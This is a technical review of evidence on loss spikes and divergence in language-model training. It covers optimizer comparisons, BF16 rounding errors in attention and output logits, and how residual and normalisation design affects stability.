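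| Learning rate | Muon, weight decay 0.1 | Muon, no decay | AdamW, weight decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 12.35 | 12.44 | 12.85 |
| 0.001 | 12.27 | 12.32 | 12.93 |
| 0.002 | 12.33 | 12.20 | 12.69 |
| 0.003 | 44.89 | 110.19 | 303.16 |

Both optimizers worked up to a learning rate of 0.002 and failed at 0.003, so on this grid their usable ranges were equally wide. Muon reached a lower perplexity at every rate, which means it learned better but doesn't show that it was more stable.

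The learning-rate sensitivity metric of Wortsman and colleagues would favour Muon. Over these four rates, with weight decay of 0.1 for both optimizers, it is about 0.33 for Muon and 0.80 for AdamW. Nearly all of the difference comes from the last row, where both models are useless, though AdamW's is worse.

None of these studies compares how training recovers from a disturbance under Muon and AdamW, or how many spikes occur with each in long runs. Kimi K2's record can't answer either question without an AdamW run on the same model and data. A fair test would run both optimizers for equally long, tune the learning rate and weight decay for each, and use the same attention safeguard in both runs or in neither.

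## Rounding errors in BF16 attention

Attention logits can also grow because of errors in computing their gradients. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen and colleagues traced the failure of their 450-million-parameter model to rounding in FlashAttention-3, which returned accurate outputs but badly wrong gradients. Correcting the gradients without changing the outputs kept the logits in the worst layers thousands of times smaller. This is unusually direct evidence for the cause, but it comes from one model trained with one random seed.

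### Two faulty layers

The loss and the gradient norm looked normal for the first 25 billion of the run's 50 billion tokens. The gradient norm first exceeded 10 at about 30 billion tokens and reached several hundred by 33.6 billion. By then, the queries and keys in layers 5 and 11 had become very large, unlike those in the other 22 layers, and almost every token in these two layers put nearly all of its attention on a single token.

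Large logits can also come with large gradients that are correct. To check for this, the team froze the model at two checkpoints and ran it on eight documents. They kept the forward pass, which computes the outputs and the loss, identical to the last bit. They changed only the backward pass, which computes the gradients, and only in layers 5 and 11. The table shows the median gradient norm of the whole model.

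| Backward pass in layers 5 and 11 | At 27.3 billion tokens | At 33.6 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3 | 36.7 | 5,354 |
| Same, with the saved output corrected for the first token only | 36.4 | 5,354 |
| Same, with the saved output corrected for all tokens | 2.5 | 19.7 |
| FP32 | 2.3 | 18.2 |

At 27.3 billion tokens, FlashAttention-3 computed a gradient 16 times larger than the accurate one, although the gradient norm recorded during training had not yet exceeded 10. At 33.6 billion tokens, the computed gradient was about 300 times larger. The numerical error therefore came before the visible blow-up.

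This swap resembles activation patching in interpretability, in which researchers replace a component's output with its output from another run and see what changes. A patched activation can put later layers into a state that doesn't occur in ordinary use. The backward swap avoids this problem because it leaves every activation unchanged. But it only locates the source of a wrong gradient at one point in training. Researchers have to train with and without such gradients to show that they made training fail.

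### A sum that should be zero

Take one query q with keys k_j, values v_j and attention weights p_j. Let u be the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention output, let a_j = u·v_j, and let ā = Σ p_j a_j be the weighted average of the a_j. The gradient with respect to the j-th logit is

g_j = p_j(a_j − ā)

These score gradients add up to zero, because Σ p_j a_j = ā and the weights p_j add up to one. The gradient with respect to the query is

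dq = α Σ g_j k_j

where α is the attention scale. If we add the same vector b to every key, dq changes by αb Σ g_j, which is zero. The query gradient therefore depends only on how the keys differ from one another. This is what we should expect, because moving all the keys together changes all the logits of a query by the same amount, and the softmax ignores such a change.

FlashAttention-3 rounds each g_j to BF16 before multiplying it by the key. Call the rounded value t_j = g_j + e_j. The rounded values need not add up to zero, so they leave a remainder ρ = Σ t_j. With k̄ = Σ p_j k_j as the mean key, the computed gradient is

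α Σ t_j k_j = dq + α Σ e_j(k_j − k̄) + αρk̄

The middle term is ordinary rounding error, and it stays small if the keys are close together. The last term, which Chen and colleagues call the leak, is the remainder times the mean key. If all the keys move away from zero together, the leak grows while the true gradient stays the same.

Chen and colleagues constructed an example with four keys in two dimensions. The query is zero, so each key gets a weight of 1/4, and α is 1/8. All four keys have 65,536 as their first coordinate.

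| Key | Exact score gradient | Rounded to BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| (65,536, 0) | 1 + 3/1024 | 1 |
| (65,536, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| (65,536, 2) | −3/1024 | −3/1024 |
| (65,536, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | −3/1024 |

Rounding to BF16 changes only the first entry, which becomes 1, the nearest BF16 number. The first coordinate of the query gradient should be 65,536/8 × 0 = 0, but after rounding it is 65,536/8 × (−3/1024) = −24. A more accurate forward pass would not help, because every input and the attention output are already exact in BF16.

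A coordinate of 65,536 is extreme. Key entries in layer 11 were typically about 240 in size at 33.6 billion tokens, and with a coordinate of 240 the same remainder would give −0.09. But when a token puts nearly all its attention on one key, the true gradient is close to zero, so even a small error can be much larger than the gradient it is added to.

### The saved output

A second error enters before the score gradients are computed. FlashAttention saves memory by not storing the attention weights. The backward pass recomputes them, and it gets ā from the saved attention output o, since u·o = ā. If rounding in o makes ā wrong by δ, every g_j shifts by −δp_j and the query gradient shifts by −αδk̄, which also points along the mean key.

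The formula left a median of 2% of the error in layer 11 unexplained across 127 documents at 33.6 billion tokens. In one document, the attention output was wrong by 0.2%, but the error in the query gradient was about 100 times as large as the gradient itself.

Most of the error in the saved output came from one instruction, which FlashAttention-3 uses before exponentiating to multiply the logits by a scale and subtract the largest scaled logit. The largest exponent should then be exactly zero, but combining the two operations can leave it slightly off. Programmers had already traced invalid numbers in BF16 attention to this step in 2024. The fix became an option in FlashAttention-2, off by default, and was never added to FlashAttention-3.

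Chen and colleagues' forward repair subtracts the largest logit before scaling. In the frozen model at 33.6 billion tokens, it reduced the gradient norm from 5,354 to 18.9, but the query gradients of the two layers were still badly wrong.

### Matched training runs

The team then trained the model from scratch in matched runs that differed only in how they computed attention. One version was their own correction, GProj, which puts the zero sum back after rounding. It replaces each t_j with

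t_j − (ρ/m) r_j

where r_j is the attention weight in BF16 and m = Σ r_j. In the four-key example this adds 3/4096 to each entry. The entries then add up to zero, and so does the first coordinate of the gradient. The ordinary rounding errors remain. GProj corrects the key gradients too, in a second pass over the data, because the program knows a query's remainder only after it has processed all the keys.

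Another version used key smoothing, which subtracts a document's average key from each of its keys before computing attention. Chen and colleagues took this technique from *SageBwd* (2026), a method for training with 8-bit attention.

The gradient errors below are medians over eight attention inputs captured from the failing run. The logit scale is the typical size of a logit at 33.6 billion tokens.

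| Attention | Error in query gradient | Logit scale, layers 5 and 11 | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3 | 773% | 12,843 and 51,057 | 1.866 |
| Key smoothing | Not reported | 10,905 and 17,272 | 1.903 |
| Forward repair | 219% | 39,205 and 49,158 | 1.679 |
| GProj | 0.34% | 8 and 7 | 1.665 |
| FP32 | 0.38% | 7 and 7 | 1.665 |

Comparing forward repair with GProj gives the best evidence about the cause, because the two versions use the same forward pass and return identical outputs for identical inputs. Their different logits must therefore come from the backward pass, which means gradient errors caused the large logits in this model. The large logits also made the errors worse, since they came with longer keys. Comparing FlashAttention-3 with FP32 could not have shown that the backward pass was responsible, because those versions also differ in the forward pass.

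Chance is an unlikely explanation even with one seed, because all three versions with inaccurate gradients developed huge logits in the same two layers and neither version with accurate gradients did.

The comparison doesn't show which rounding step leaves the harmful remainder. Forward repair still saves the output in BF16, which leaves a small error in ā. That error, like rounding the score gradients, keeps the gradients from adding up to zero, and GProj removes the remainder whatever its source. A run that saved the output in FP32 but still rounded the score gradients would separate the two sources. Chen and colleagues did not train their own model with the attention output in FP32, but they report that the developers of Kimi K3 keep it in FP32 during training.

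It is also unclear how the growth begins. On the healthy weights of the GProj and FP32 runs, FlashAttention-3's query gradient in layer 11 was off by only about 12%, no worse than with cuDNN, NVIDIA's own attention program. The team reports no logit scales from before 23.1 billion tokens, and by then those of the FlashAttention-3 run had already passed 5,000.

Key smoothing delayed the blow-up by about 3 billion tokens but did not prevent it. Smoothing shortens the mean key but leaves the remainder in place. When attention concentrates on one key, the attention-weighted mean is close to that key, and subtracting the document's average does little to shorten it. This run also used the unrepaired forward pass, so we can't infer from it how smoothing and forward repair would work together.

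Wortsman and colleagues found that every model with a largest logit above about 10,000 diverged. In the forward-repair run, even the *typical* logits were several times that size in two layers, yet the run trained to the end and finished only 0.014 nats behind FP32.

GProj added 4.7% to the time of a training step, measured on sequences of 4,096 tokens. The fastest FP32 version added 33%.

### An earlier explosion in GPT-2

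The saved output was already a suspected cause of exploding loss in GPT-2, a smaller, early language model. For more than two years, users had reported that GPT-2's loss could explode after several thousand steps of training with FlashAttention in BF16. *Is Flash Attention Stable?* (2024) found that FlashAttention deviated about ten times as much as ordinary attention in BF16, but a larger deviation doesn't by itself explain why the loss explodes.

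In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) reproduced the failure in a 12-layer GPT-2 trained with AdamW. They recorded the batches of a failing run, then replayed them in the same order while changing one part of the computation at a time.

| Change to BF16 FlashAttention-2 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Process the whole sequence at once instead of in blocks | Fails |
| Use FlashAttention only in layer 2 | Fails |
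| Use ordinary attention only in layer 2 | Stable |
| Compute ā from the attention weights, not the saved output | Stable |
| Compute the attention output in FP32 | Stable |
| Compute it in FP32 for only six of the 12 heads | Stable |

The second and third rows show that FlashAttention in layer 2 was necessary and sufficient for the failure in this setup. The later rows narrow the cause to the saved output of a few heads. To save time, Qiu and Yao used an early-warning indicator to identify failing configurations, so some of these outcomes may come from the indicator rather than a completed run.

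Qiu and Yao give two reasons why the rounding errors didn't cancel over time. First, if ā is wrong by δ for some token, the error in the gradient of the query weights is proportional to δ times a matrix formed from that token's mean key and input vector, and these matrices looked similar across tokens and training steps. Second, the errors in ā summed to a positive number over the 100 steps that Qiu and Yao examined before the failure. The errors therefore kept pushing the query weights in one direction, and the spectral norm of those weights grew.

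The second reason explains why the errors tended to have the same sign. Before normalising the attention weights, the program scales them so that the largest is exactly 1. If several keys tie for the largest logit, it adds their values unchanged. In some features, nearly all the values were negative. In one addition that Qiu and Yao traced, the exact sum was −4.70399. The nearest BF16 numbers are −4.6875 and −4.71875, with a midpoint of −4.703125.

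Two BF16 numbers of similar size often add up to a value exactly halfway between two neighbouring BF16 numbers. The usual rule then rounds to the neighbour whose last bit is zero, which is up about as often as down. Here, small negative contributions from other keys had pushed the sum just below the midpoint, so it rounded down to −4.71875, an error of −0.0148. When the large values add up to a number that BF16 can represent, rounding drops the small contributions and leaves a much smaller positive error, so the negative errors dominate.

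In both accounts, the saved output causes the explosion and the error points along the mean key. Qiu and Yao trace the output error to additions with tied logits in their GPT-2, while Chen and colleagues trace it to the merged scaling step in their model. Correcting the output also prevented the explosion in the forward-repair run, which supports Qiu and Yao's central claim. That run doesn't establish whether the query gradients in Qiu and Yao's stabilised models were accurate, but a comparison with FP32 would.

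### The dispute over the remedy

Qiu and Yao's remedy prevents any attention weight from being exactly 1 before normalisation. When several keys tie for the largest logit r, the program subtracts 2r from every logit if r is positive and nothing if r is negative, instead of the usual r. In exact arithmetic, subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the softmax's output, so the model stays the same. With this change, GPT-2 trained without an explosion for 600,000 steps under both AdamW and Muon, and a larger GPT-2 did so for 100,000 steps.

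Chen and colleagues tested the released code in their 450-million-parameter model, after checking that their faster version matched it byte for byte. The run fell behind one using ordinary FlashAttention-3 from about 2.5 billion tokens, and its loss later stalled at about 2.3. They stopped it at 13.2 billion tokens, when the FlashAttention-3 run had reached a loss of about 1.87.

They attribute the stall to underflow, where numbers become too small to represent or use. After the program subtracts 2r, no weight can exceed e^(−r), which is about 10⁻¹³ at r = 30. Even the 512 weights in a block then add up to less than 10⁻¹⁰. The released code replaces any sum below 10⁻¹⁰ with 10⁻¹⁰, which ruins the normalisation. Ties are also common among large logits, because nearby large numbers often round to the same BF16 value. At 12.6 billion tokens, about half the query rows in layers 15 to 23 had this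 problem in every block.

Qiu and Yao warn that subtracting 2r can cause underflow when a row has a single, very large maximum, so they restrict the change to ties. But a tie between two very large logits causes the same underflow. The failed run is strong evidence against using the remedy in models with large logits. It provides little evidence about their explanation of the GPT-2 failure, because the remedy itself introduced the fault that made the run fail.

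Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) used the explanation but not the remedy. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* describes an attention program for newer NVIDIA chips that computes ā from the attention weights for the first 128 tokens of each sequence. Its query gradients were off by at most 1.5%, compared with 0.24% for FlashAttention-4.

Stashuk and colleagues measured these errors on random Gaussian inputs, which test weakly for this leak because it requires long keys and concentrated attention. FlashAttention-3 also has small errors on most artificial inputs. Across Chen and colleagues' 58 artificial cases, its median query-gradient error was 0.26%, but its largest was 4,794%.

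### Other models and other programs

FlashAttention-2 made the same backward errors as FlashAttention-3 on the inputs captured from the failing run. The fused attention programs in cuDNN and PyTorch, which also avoid storing the full table of attention weights, did about as badly as forward repair, with query-gradient errors around 2.2 times the size of the gradient. Chen and colleagues did not train models with these programs, so we don't know whether the errors would build up the same way.

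Their model was also unusual in that it used learned weights to combine the outputs of earlier layers, instead of a standard residual stream. It had no query-key normalisation, and its weight matrices were trained with Muon and no weight decay, a combination that already favours growing weights. Query-key normalisation would probably have kept the keys short and the leak small, but they did not test this.

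In a control experiment, the researchers trained ordinary 102-million-parameter transformers with three seeds and two learning rates. At the lower rate, the whole-model gradient stayed within 0.9% of an FP32 reference. At four times that rate, the runs became unstable, with gradient norms of up to 4,914. When the researchers repeated the backward swap at the highest peak, the FP32 norm was nearly the same, at 4,989. The gradients were large but essentially correct, so this instability must have had another cause. The swap can therefore rule out the attention program as a cause of instability as well as implicate it.

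The control doesn't show that ordinary transformers avoid the failure. Each run lasted 8,000 steps on batches of eight sequences, or about 0.26 billion tokens, while the larger model looked healthy for nearly 100 times as long. The control's queries were also only about a fifth of the size that layer 11's queries reached in the failing run. A stronger test would train an ordinary 450-million-parameter transformer for the full 50 billion tokens, with forward repair and with GProj, using several seeds for each.

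## Output logits under AdamW in low precision

Over a long run, AdamW can push all of a language model's output logits in the same direction. This shift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but in BF16 it makes the differences between the logits less precise. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues found that small models that diverged with a BF16 output layer trained stably when that layer used FP32. This is good evidence that rounding in the output layer is a necessary step in the failure. It is less clear which rounding error causes the failure, or whether the same failure occurs at ordinary learning rates.

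### How the mean output embedding drifts

The output layer computes the logits z = Eh, where h is the model's last vector and each row e_i of E is the output embedding of one token. Let p_i be the probability that the model gives to token i, and let y_i be 1 for the actual next token and 0 for all others. The gradient of the loss with respect to e_i is

(p_i − y_i)h

The p_i and the y_i each sum to one, so these gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary. SGD multiplies them all by the same learning rate, so it moves the individual embeddings but leaves their mean μ unchanged. The same is true with momentum.

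Adam divides each gradient by its own √v, so the resulting updates need not sum to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) found in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that v is roughly proportional to a token's frequency. A token that is 100 times rarer therefore has a √v about ten times smaller, and the same gradient moves its embedding about ten times as far.

Suppose the averaged gradients in one coordinate are −0.02 for a common token and 0.01 for each of two rare ones, so the three sum to zero. If √v is 0.1 for the common token and 0.01 for the rare ones, dividing by √v gives scaled gradients of −0.2, 1 and 1. These sum to 1.8, so the mean embedding moves by −0.6 times the learning rate.

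To test this explanation, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk gave every token the same v, the average over the vocabulary. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, this change reduced the length of the mean embedding from 2.14 to 0.11. The unequal scaling therefore caused nearly all of the drift.

The drift affects the logits because the mean logit is μ·h. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) also found that h tends to align with μ in runs prone to diverge, which makes the mean logit even larger.

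### Why a common shift matters in BF16

As in attention, adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the loss stays the same. The gradient that the output layer passes back to the rest of the model, Eᵀ(p − y), also stays the same, because subtracting μ from every row of E changes it by μ Σ(p_i − y_i), which is zero. Without weight decay, drift in the embeddings would therefore not change how the model trains.

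Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities in exact arithmetic, but it can in BF16, because the gaps between BF16 numbers widen as the numbers grow. For example, logits of 4 and 5 give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. Adding 296 to both gives 300 and 301, which both round to 300 in BF16, so each probability becomes 0.5. Softmax programs subtract the largest logit before exponentiating, but this can't restore a difference that was already lost in the output layer.

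Rounding does more damage when the mean logit is large relative to the spread of the logits around it. If their standard deviation is 2, the typical rounding error is about 0.5% of that spread for logits near 4 and about 29% for logits near 300. Chen and colleagues measured the error in training by recomputing the logits in FP32 from the same hidden vectors. At all the learning rates they tested, the ratio of the error to the spread grew with the ratio of the mean to the spread.

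### Slow divergence at three precisions

The resulting failures are divergences, because the loss never recovers, though Chen and colleagues call them time-bomb spikes. The two 404-million-parameter runs with nearly matching loss curves, one of which diverged late, came from a sweep of seven peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Each model trained on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the compute-optimal amount. At higher learning rates, the logits grew more and several runs diverged.

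Training length also matters. In models with 28 million parameters, runs of 16 billion tokens ended with larger logits and a rising loss, while shorter runs ended before the loss got much worse.

The team then varied the precision of the output layer in the 28-million-parameter models while keeping the rest of the network in the usual mixture of BF16 and FP32. "BF16 mixed" uses the same mixture for the output layer, and "BF16 true" also stores that layer's weights and optimizer averages in BF16. The table shows how many of five seeds diverged over 16 billion tokens.

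| Output layer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 0 |
| BF16 mixed | Not reported | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| BF16 true | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, all five BF16 mixed-precision runs failed and none of the five FP32 runs did. If precision made no difference, the chance of all five failures falling in the BF16 group would be 1 in 252.

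FP32 blocks only the rounding step of the proposed causal chain. AdamW is still used and the logits still grow, so large logits alone were not enough to cause divergence in these runs. Keeping the logits small could not have shown this, because it removes both the large logits and the rounding errors.

The comparison between the two BF16 settings is harder to interpret because storing weights in BF16 also discards small updates. For example, adding less than 1/256 to a weight of 1 has no effect. The earlier failures under BF16 true could come partly from these lost updates.

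### Errors in the gradient of the loss

An FP32 output layer improves the gradients as well as the logits, so its success doesn't show that rounding of the logits is what matters. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, examined another error, which occurs when the model is very confident in the right token. Let m be the margin of that token's logit over all the others combined (over the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials). The model gives the right token a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the gradient for its logit is

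1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1 = −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m))

The two sides are equal in exact arithmetic. Standard programs compute the left side, where 1 + e^(−m) rounds to exactly 1 when e^(−m) is very small. The correct token's gradient then becomes zero once m exceeds about 5.5 in BF16 or 16.6 in FP32. The gradients for the wrong tokens stay positive, so the sum over the vocabulary is no longer zero. Barron and colleagues' correction computes the right side, which keeps the small e^(−m) term.

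Chen and colleagues tried this correction in their 28-million-parameter models at a learning rate of 0.1. Under BF16 true, it delayed the divergence, but all five seeds still failed. Under BF16 mixed, none failed within 16 billion tokens, even though the logits and their rounding errors kept growing and stayed far larger than in runs with z-loss, a penalty on large logits.

The BF16 mixed result complicates the proposed causal chain because the logits still had large rounding errors, yet training did not fail within the run. Errors in the gradient of the loss may also be necessary for failure. Alternatively, the correction may have only postponed the failure, as it did under BF16 true. Longer runs would show which explanation is right. Another test would keep the whole output layer and the corrected loss in FP32 and round only the logits to BF16. If training still diverged, rounding the logits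 would be enough to cause the failure.

Errors in the loss gradient could also drive the growth of the logits, because they too keep the gradients from adding up to zero. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that they do in image classifiers and in small networks that learn modular arithmetic. The mean output vector and the mean feature vector push each other in opposite directions and grow exponentially, which ends in a spike. Computing only the loss in FP64 (53 significant bits) or forcing the gradients to add up to zero removed these spikes.

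Liu and colleagues got a different result with a language model of 110 million parameters. About 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each batch had a loss of exactly zero, so the rounding error did occur. But after 100,000 steps the mean logit was 183 with the loss in FP32 and 498 with the loss in FP64. Rounding in the loss can't have made the logits grow, since they grew more in FP64. Removing the mean of the output embeddings did stabilise the logits.

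Liu and colleagues attribute this growth to uneven token frequencies, which they think give the output embeddings a large mean that reinforces itself. But the gradients of these embeddings sum to zero across the vocabulary however uneven the frequencies are, so the mean would not move under plain SGD. Uneven frequencies need something like Adam's scaling to have this effect, so the two explanations are compatible.

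### What the remedies change

The usual remedy is z-loss, which the PaLM team introduced. It adds a penalty to the loss:

λ(ln Z)², where Z = Σ exp(z_i)

The coefficient λ is typically 0.0001. For a vocabulary of two tokens with logits of 4 and 5, the penalty is 0.003. If both logits rise by 296, the penalty becomes 9.1, so minimizing the loss now favors undoing the shift.

Stollenwerk and colleagues propose μ-centering, which subtracts the mean output embedding from every output embedding after each step. A softer version, μ-loss, penalises the squared length of this mean. They compared both with other remedies in models with 16 to 221 million parameters, trained on 13.1 billion tokens at seven learning rates. The table gives the largest model's learning-rate sensitivity (lower is better), using the measure that Wortsman and colleagues introduced.

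| Remedy | How it limits the logits | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.412 |
| Weight decay | Shrinks all weights | 0.253 |
| z-loss | Penalises (ln Z)² | 0.109 |
| Soft-capping | Replaces each logit z with 30 tanh(z/30) | 0.073 |
| μ-centering | Subtracts the mean embedding | 0.061 |
| μ-loss | Penalises the mean embedding | 0.056 |

Stollenwerk and colleagues don't rank the last three against one another because whether a run diverges is partly random. Runs with z-loss sometimes diverged at high learning rates. z-loss also needed more tuning than μ-loss, which worked about equally well with any coefficient from 0.0001 to 100.

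The success of μ-centering is strong evidence that finite precision matters. In exact arithmetic, centering would leave the predictions, the loss and all the gradients unchanged, so it could not stabilise training. These models used no weight decay except when it was the remedy being tested, and their input and output embeddings were separate, so the benefit of centering must have come from more accurate arithmetic. Like the FP32 comparison, this result doesn't identify which rounding error was responsible.

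We can't draw the same conclusion from z-loss, because it would change training even in exact arithmetic. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (Kim, 2026) shows that z-loss adds 2λ ln Z · p to the gradient with respect to the logits. This extra gradient also flows back through the output layer into the rest of the model.

Chen and colleagues prevent the drift by training the output layer with SGD and momentum, while AdamW trains everything else. They compared this method with z-loss and μ-centering in the 28-million-parameter models at a learning rate of 0.1. In both BF16 settings, all three methods prevented divergence in five seeds and kept the rounding error low. The team concludes that controlling rounding error is one reason all three work.

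However, this shared effect may not be why each method works. Switching to SGD also removes the large steps that Adam takes for rare tokens, which could itself stabilise training. The smaller steps also worsen the final loss, which under BF16 true was noticeably higher for the SGD runs than for those with z-loss or μ-centering.

To test the shared explanation, one could add errors to the logits of a run that uses z-loss or SGD, matching their size to the rounding errors in an untreated run. If the run still trained well, the remedy must be doing more than reducing rounding error.

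### Fast spikes and normalisation gains

Chen and colleagues also studied fast spikes, from which the loss usually recovers. They trained five matched pairs of 162-million-parameter models, with learned RMSNorm gains in only one model of each pair. Every model without the gains had fast spikes, and every model with them trained smoothly. The gains also greatly reduced the growth of the output logits.

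This is good evidence that the gains prevent fast spikes at these settings, but it doesn't show how. One possibility is that a gain before the output layer lets the model adjust the length of h directly, so the output embeddings don't have to grow as much. Adding only that gain would test this.

The mean logit swung sharply during these spikes, and a few tokens accounted for most of the rise in loss. In the worst case, the model had to complete the word "Commandery" after "Command". It gave an unrelated word fragment a logit of 782, and the loss was 610 nats. Replacing "Command" with a comma cut the loss to 12.7.

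Removing bad examples didn't solve the problem, although such sensitivity suggests that they are to blame. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss eliminated the visible spikes but made the model learn less well. Skipping every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above the recent average only postponed the next spike, even though the team also restored an earlier optimizer state.

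The precision comparison covered only the slow divergences, so we can't assume that rounding also causes fast spikes. The remedies give some reason to doubt that it does. The table shows final losses for 404-million-parameter models without learned gains.

| Peak learning rate | AdamW | z-loss | μ-centering | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.145 | 3.25 | 3.21 | 3.22 | 3.18 |
| 0.175 | 11.13 | 3.25 | 3.23 | 3.17 |
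| 0.21 | 11.01 | 3.29 | 5.14 | 3.17 |
| 0.3 | 28.24 | 6.59 | 7.12 | 3.17 |

μ-centering removes the drift completely, but it failed at 0.21, where SGD with momentum still worked. SGD must therefore do something else that helps at high learning rates, and its smaller steps for rare tokens are an obvious candidate.

### Evidence at ordinary settings

In the 28-million-parameter models, training under BF16 mixed precision, the standard setting for large runs, failed only at learning rates of 0.03 or more. None of the five seeds failed at 0.01. Chen and colleagues also used small batches and no weight decay, because preliminary runs had shown that small batches make the failure happen sooner and weight decay delays it. They acknowledge that their findings may not fully transfer to larger models at normal settings. Their largest comparison of the remedies used 1.4 billion parameters and a single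 seed.

The FP32 result is limited too, since it covers only one learning rate and 16 billion tokens, and the logits were still growing. FP32 numbers also lie farther apart as they get larger, so a much longer run could in principle have the same problem.

There is some evidence that output logits also grow in more typical models. *Baichuan 2* (2023), which describes two language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, reports very large logits and a penalty added on the largest one. The penalty was meant to keep large logits from distorting generated text when the software penalises repetition, so the report doesn't show that logit growth made training unstable. In a model similar to the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) reports much larger raw logits with AdamW on the output layer than with optimizers that remove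 the shared part of each update. AdamW's validation loss was only slightly higher.

Developers of large models could measure the rounding error without provoking a failure by recomputing the output logits in FP32 for a small sample of text every few thousand steps. They could then compare the error with the spread of the logits. If the error stayed small throughout a run that diverged, rounding of the logits would be an unlikely cause. If the error grew before the run diverged, developers could test whether it mattered by switching copies of the run to an FP32 output layer before the loss rose.

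## Residual connections and the gain through depth

Training can fail if the signal grows or shrinks too much as it passes through the layers. An ordinary residual connection guards against this by passing the signal on unchanged. Hyper-connections, a newer design, replace it with learned matrices. In a 27-billion-parameter model trained at DeepSeek, these matrices amplified the signal up to 3,000-fold, and the loss surged. Constraining the matrices removed both problems, but the comparison doesn't show that the amplification caused the surge.

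### Normalisation before or after the addition

Each layer adds its output to its input, so the whole stack unrolls into a sum:

x(L) = x(0) + f₀(x(0)) + f₁(x(1)) + … + f_{L−1}(x(L−1))

In the backward pass, each layer multiplies the gradient by I + J, where I is the identity matrix and J contains the derivatives of that layer's f. The identity terms carry a copy of the gradient to the first layer, however small the J's are.

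Whether this copy arrives intact depends on where the normalisation sits:

post-norm: x_new = Norm(x + f(x))

pre-norm: x_new = x + f(Norm(x))

The original transformer used post-norm, which adds each sub-layer's output f(x) to its input x and then normalises the sum. Suppose x and f(x) are unrelated and their entries have a typical size of 1. Their sum then has a typical size of √2, so the normalisation divides it by √2, and does the same to the gradient in the backward pass. A 24-layer model has 48 such steps, because each layer has an attention sub-layer and a feed-forward sub-layer. The direct path, which skips the sub-layers, then delivers only about one part in 17 million of the gradient, and the rest passes through the sub-layers' weights. In a pre-norm model, the direct path has no normalisation until the one before the output layer.

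*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020), by Xiong and colleagues, showed that post-norm models start with large gradients near the output, which would explain why they need learning-rate warm-up. Pre-norm models trained without it. But according to *A Survey of Transformers* (2021), a later analysis found no gradient imbalance in post-norm encoders and proposed a different cause. In the example above, every post-norm sub-layer supplies half the variance of its output, while the 48th pre-norm sub-layer supplies only 1/49. A small change to the weights therefore shifts the output of a post-norm model much more than that of a pre-norm model. Moving the normalisation helps under either explanation, so the improvement doesn't show which one is correct.

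It can also be hard to tell whether switching to pre-norm is what helped. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* reports that the spikes in training the MIST chemistry models stopped after a switch to pre-norm, but the same run also used a lower β₂, the decay rate of Adam's running average of squared gradients.

### Small layers and a large shortcut

Pre-norm models still spike. Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*, looked for the reason in how much each sub-layer can enlarge the gradient. For a feed-forward sub-layer with normally distributed weights and no non-linearity, they derived an upper limit of

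1 + σ₁σ₂(√d + √d_ff)² / σ_x

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the entries in the feed-forward network's two weight matrices, d and d_ff are the widths of the residual stream (or shortcut) and the feed-forward network, and σ_x is the standard deviation of the stream's entries. The division by σ_x comes from the normalisation layer, which magnifies both a small stream and its gradient. The limit stays low if the sub-layers start with small weights and the stream starts large.

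Standard initialisation meets the first condition but not the second. In Takase and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model, the fraction is about 0.52/σ_x. The token embeddings start with a standard deviation of 0.013, so the limit for the first layer is about 40. Multiplying the embeddings by √d, which is 48 here, lowers the limit to 1.8. Without this scaling, the limit is about 27 for their 350-million-parameter model and 47 for their 13-billion-parameter one, which fits their observation that larger models spiked more often.

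They varied both conditions. The table shows the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with perplexity on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| Initial sub-layer weights | Embeddings not scaled | Embeddings scaled by √d |
|---|---|---|
| Not reduced for depth | Spikes, 30.10 | Fewer spikes, 23.16 |
| Reduced for depth | Spikes, 22.58 | No spikes, 21.29 |

In these runs, the 13-billion-parameter model failed only with both the higher learning rate and unscaled embeddings. At a learning rate of 0.0003, training broke down after about 10,000 steps without scaled embeddings but ran to the end with them. At 0.0001, both versions trained about equally well. The runs used β₂ = 0.95, so a short optimizer memory did not prevent the failure.

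The theory also explains why spikes depend on sequence length. Early in training, attention is nearly uniform, so a longer sequence means averaging over more tokens, which makes the attention output and the residual stream smaller. Takase and colleagues trained the 350-million-parameter model on sequences of 128 to 2,048 tokens, with the same number of tokens per batch, and saw spikes only at 1,024 and 2,048.

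These experiments are good evidence that the two conditions matter, but weaker evidence that they work by limiting the gradient. The formula gives an upper bound on the gradient at the start of training, and a high bound doesn't mean that the gradient will reach it 10,000 steps later. Adam also cancels any constant factor that enlarges the gradient, so only a sudden change in the gradient would disturb its updates. And scaling up the embeddings makes each layer's contribution relatively smaller, which would also help if the instability came from the output's sensitivity to weight changes. Takase and colleagues advise combining their conditions with other safeguards.

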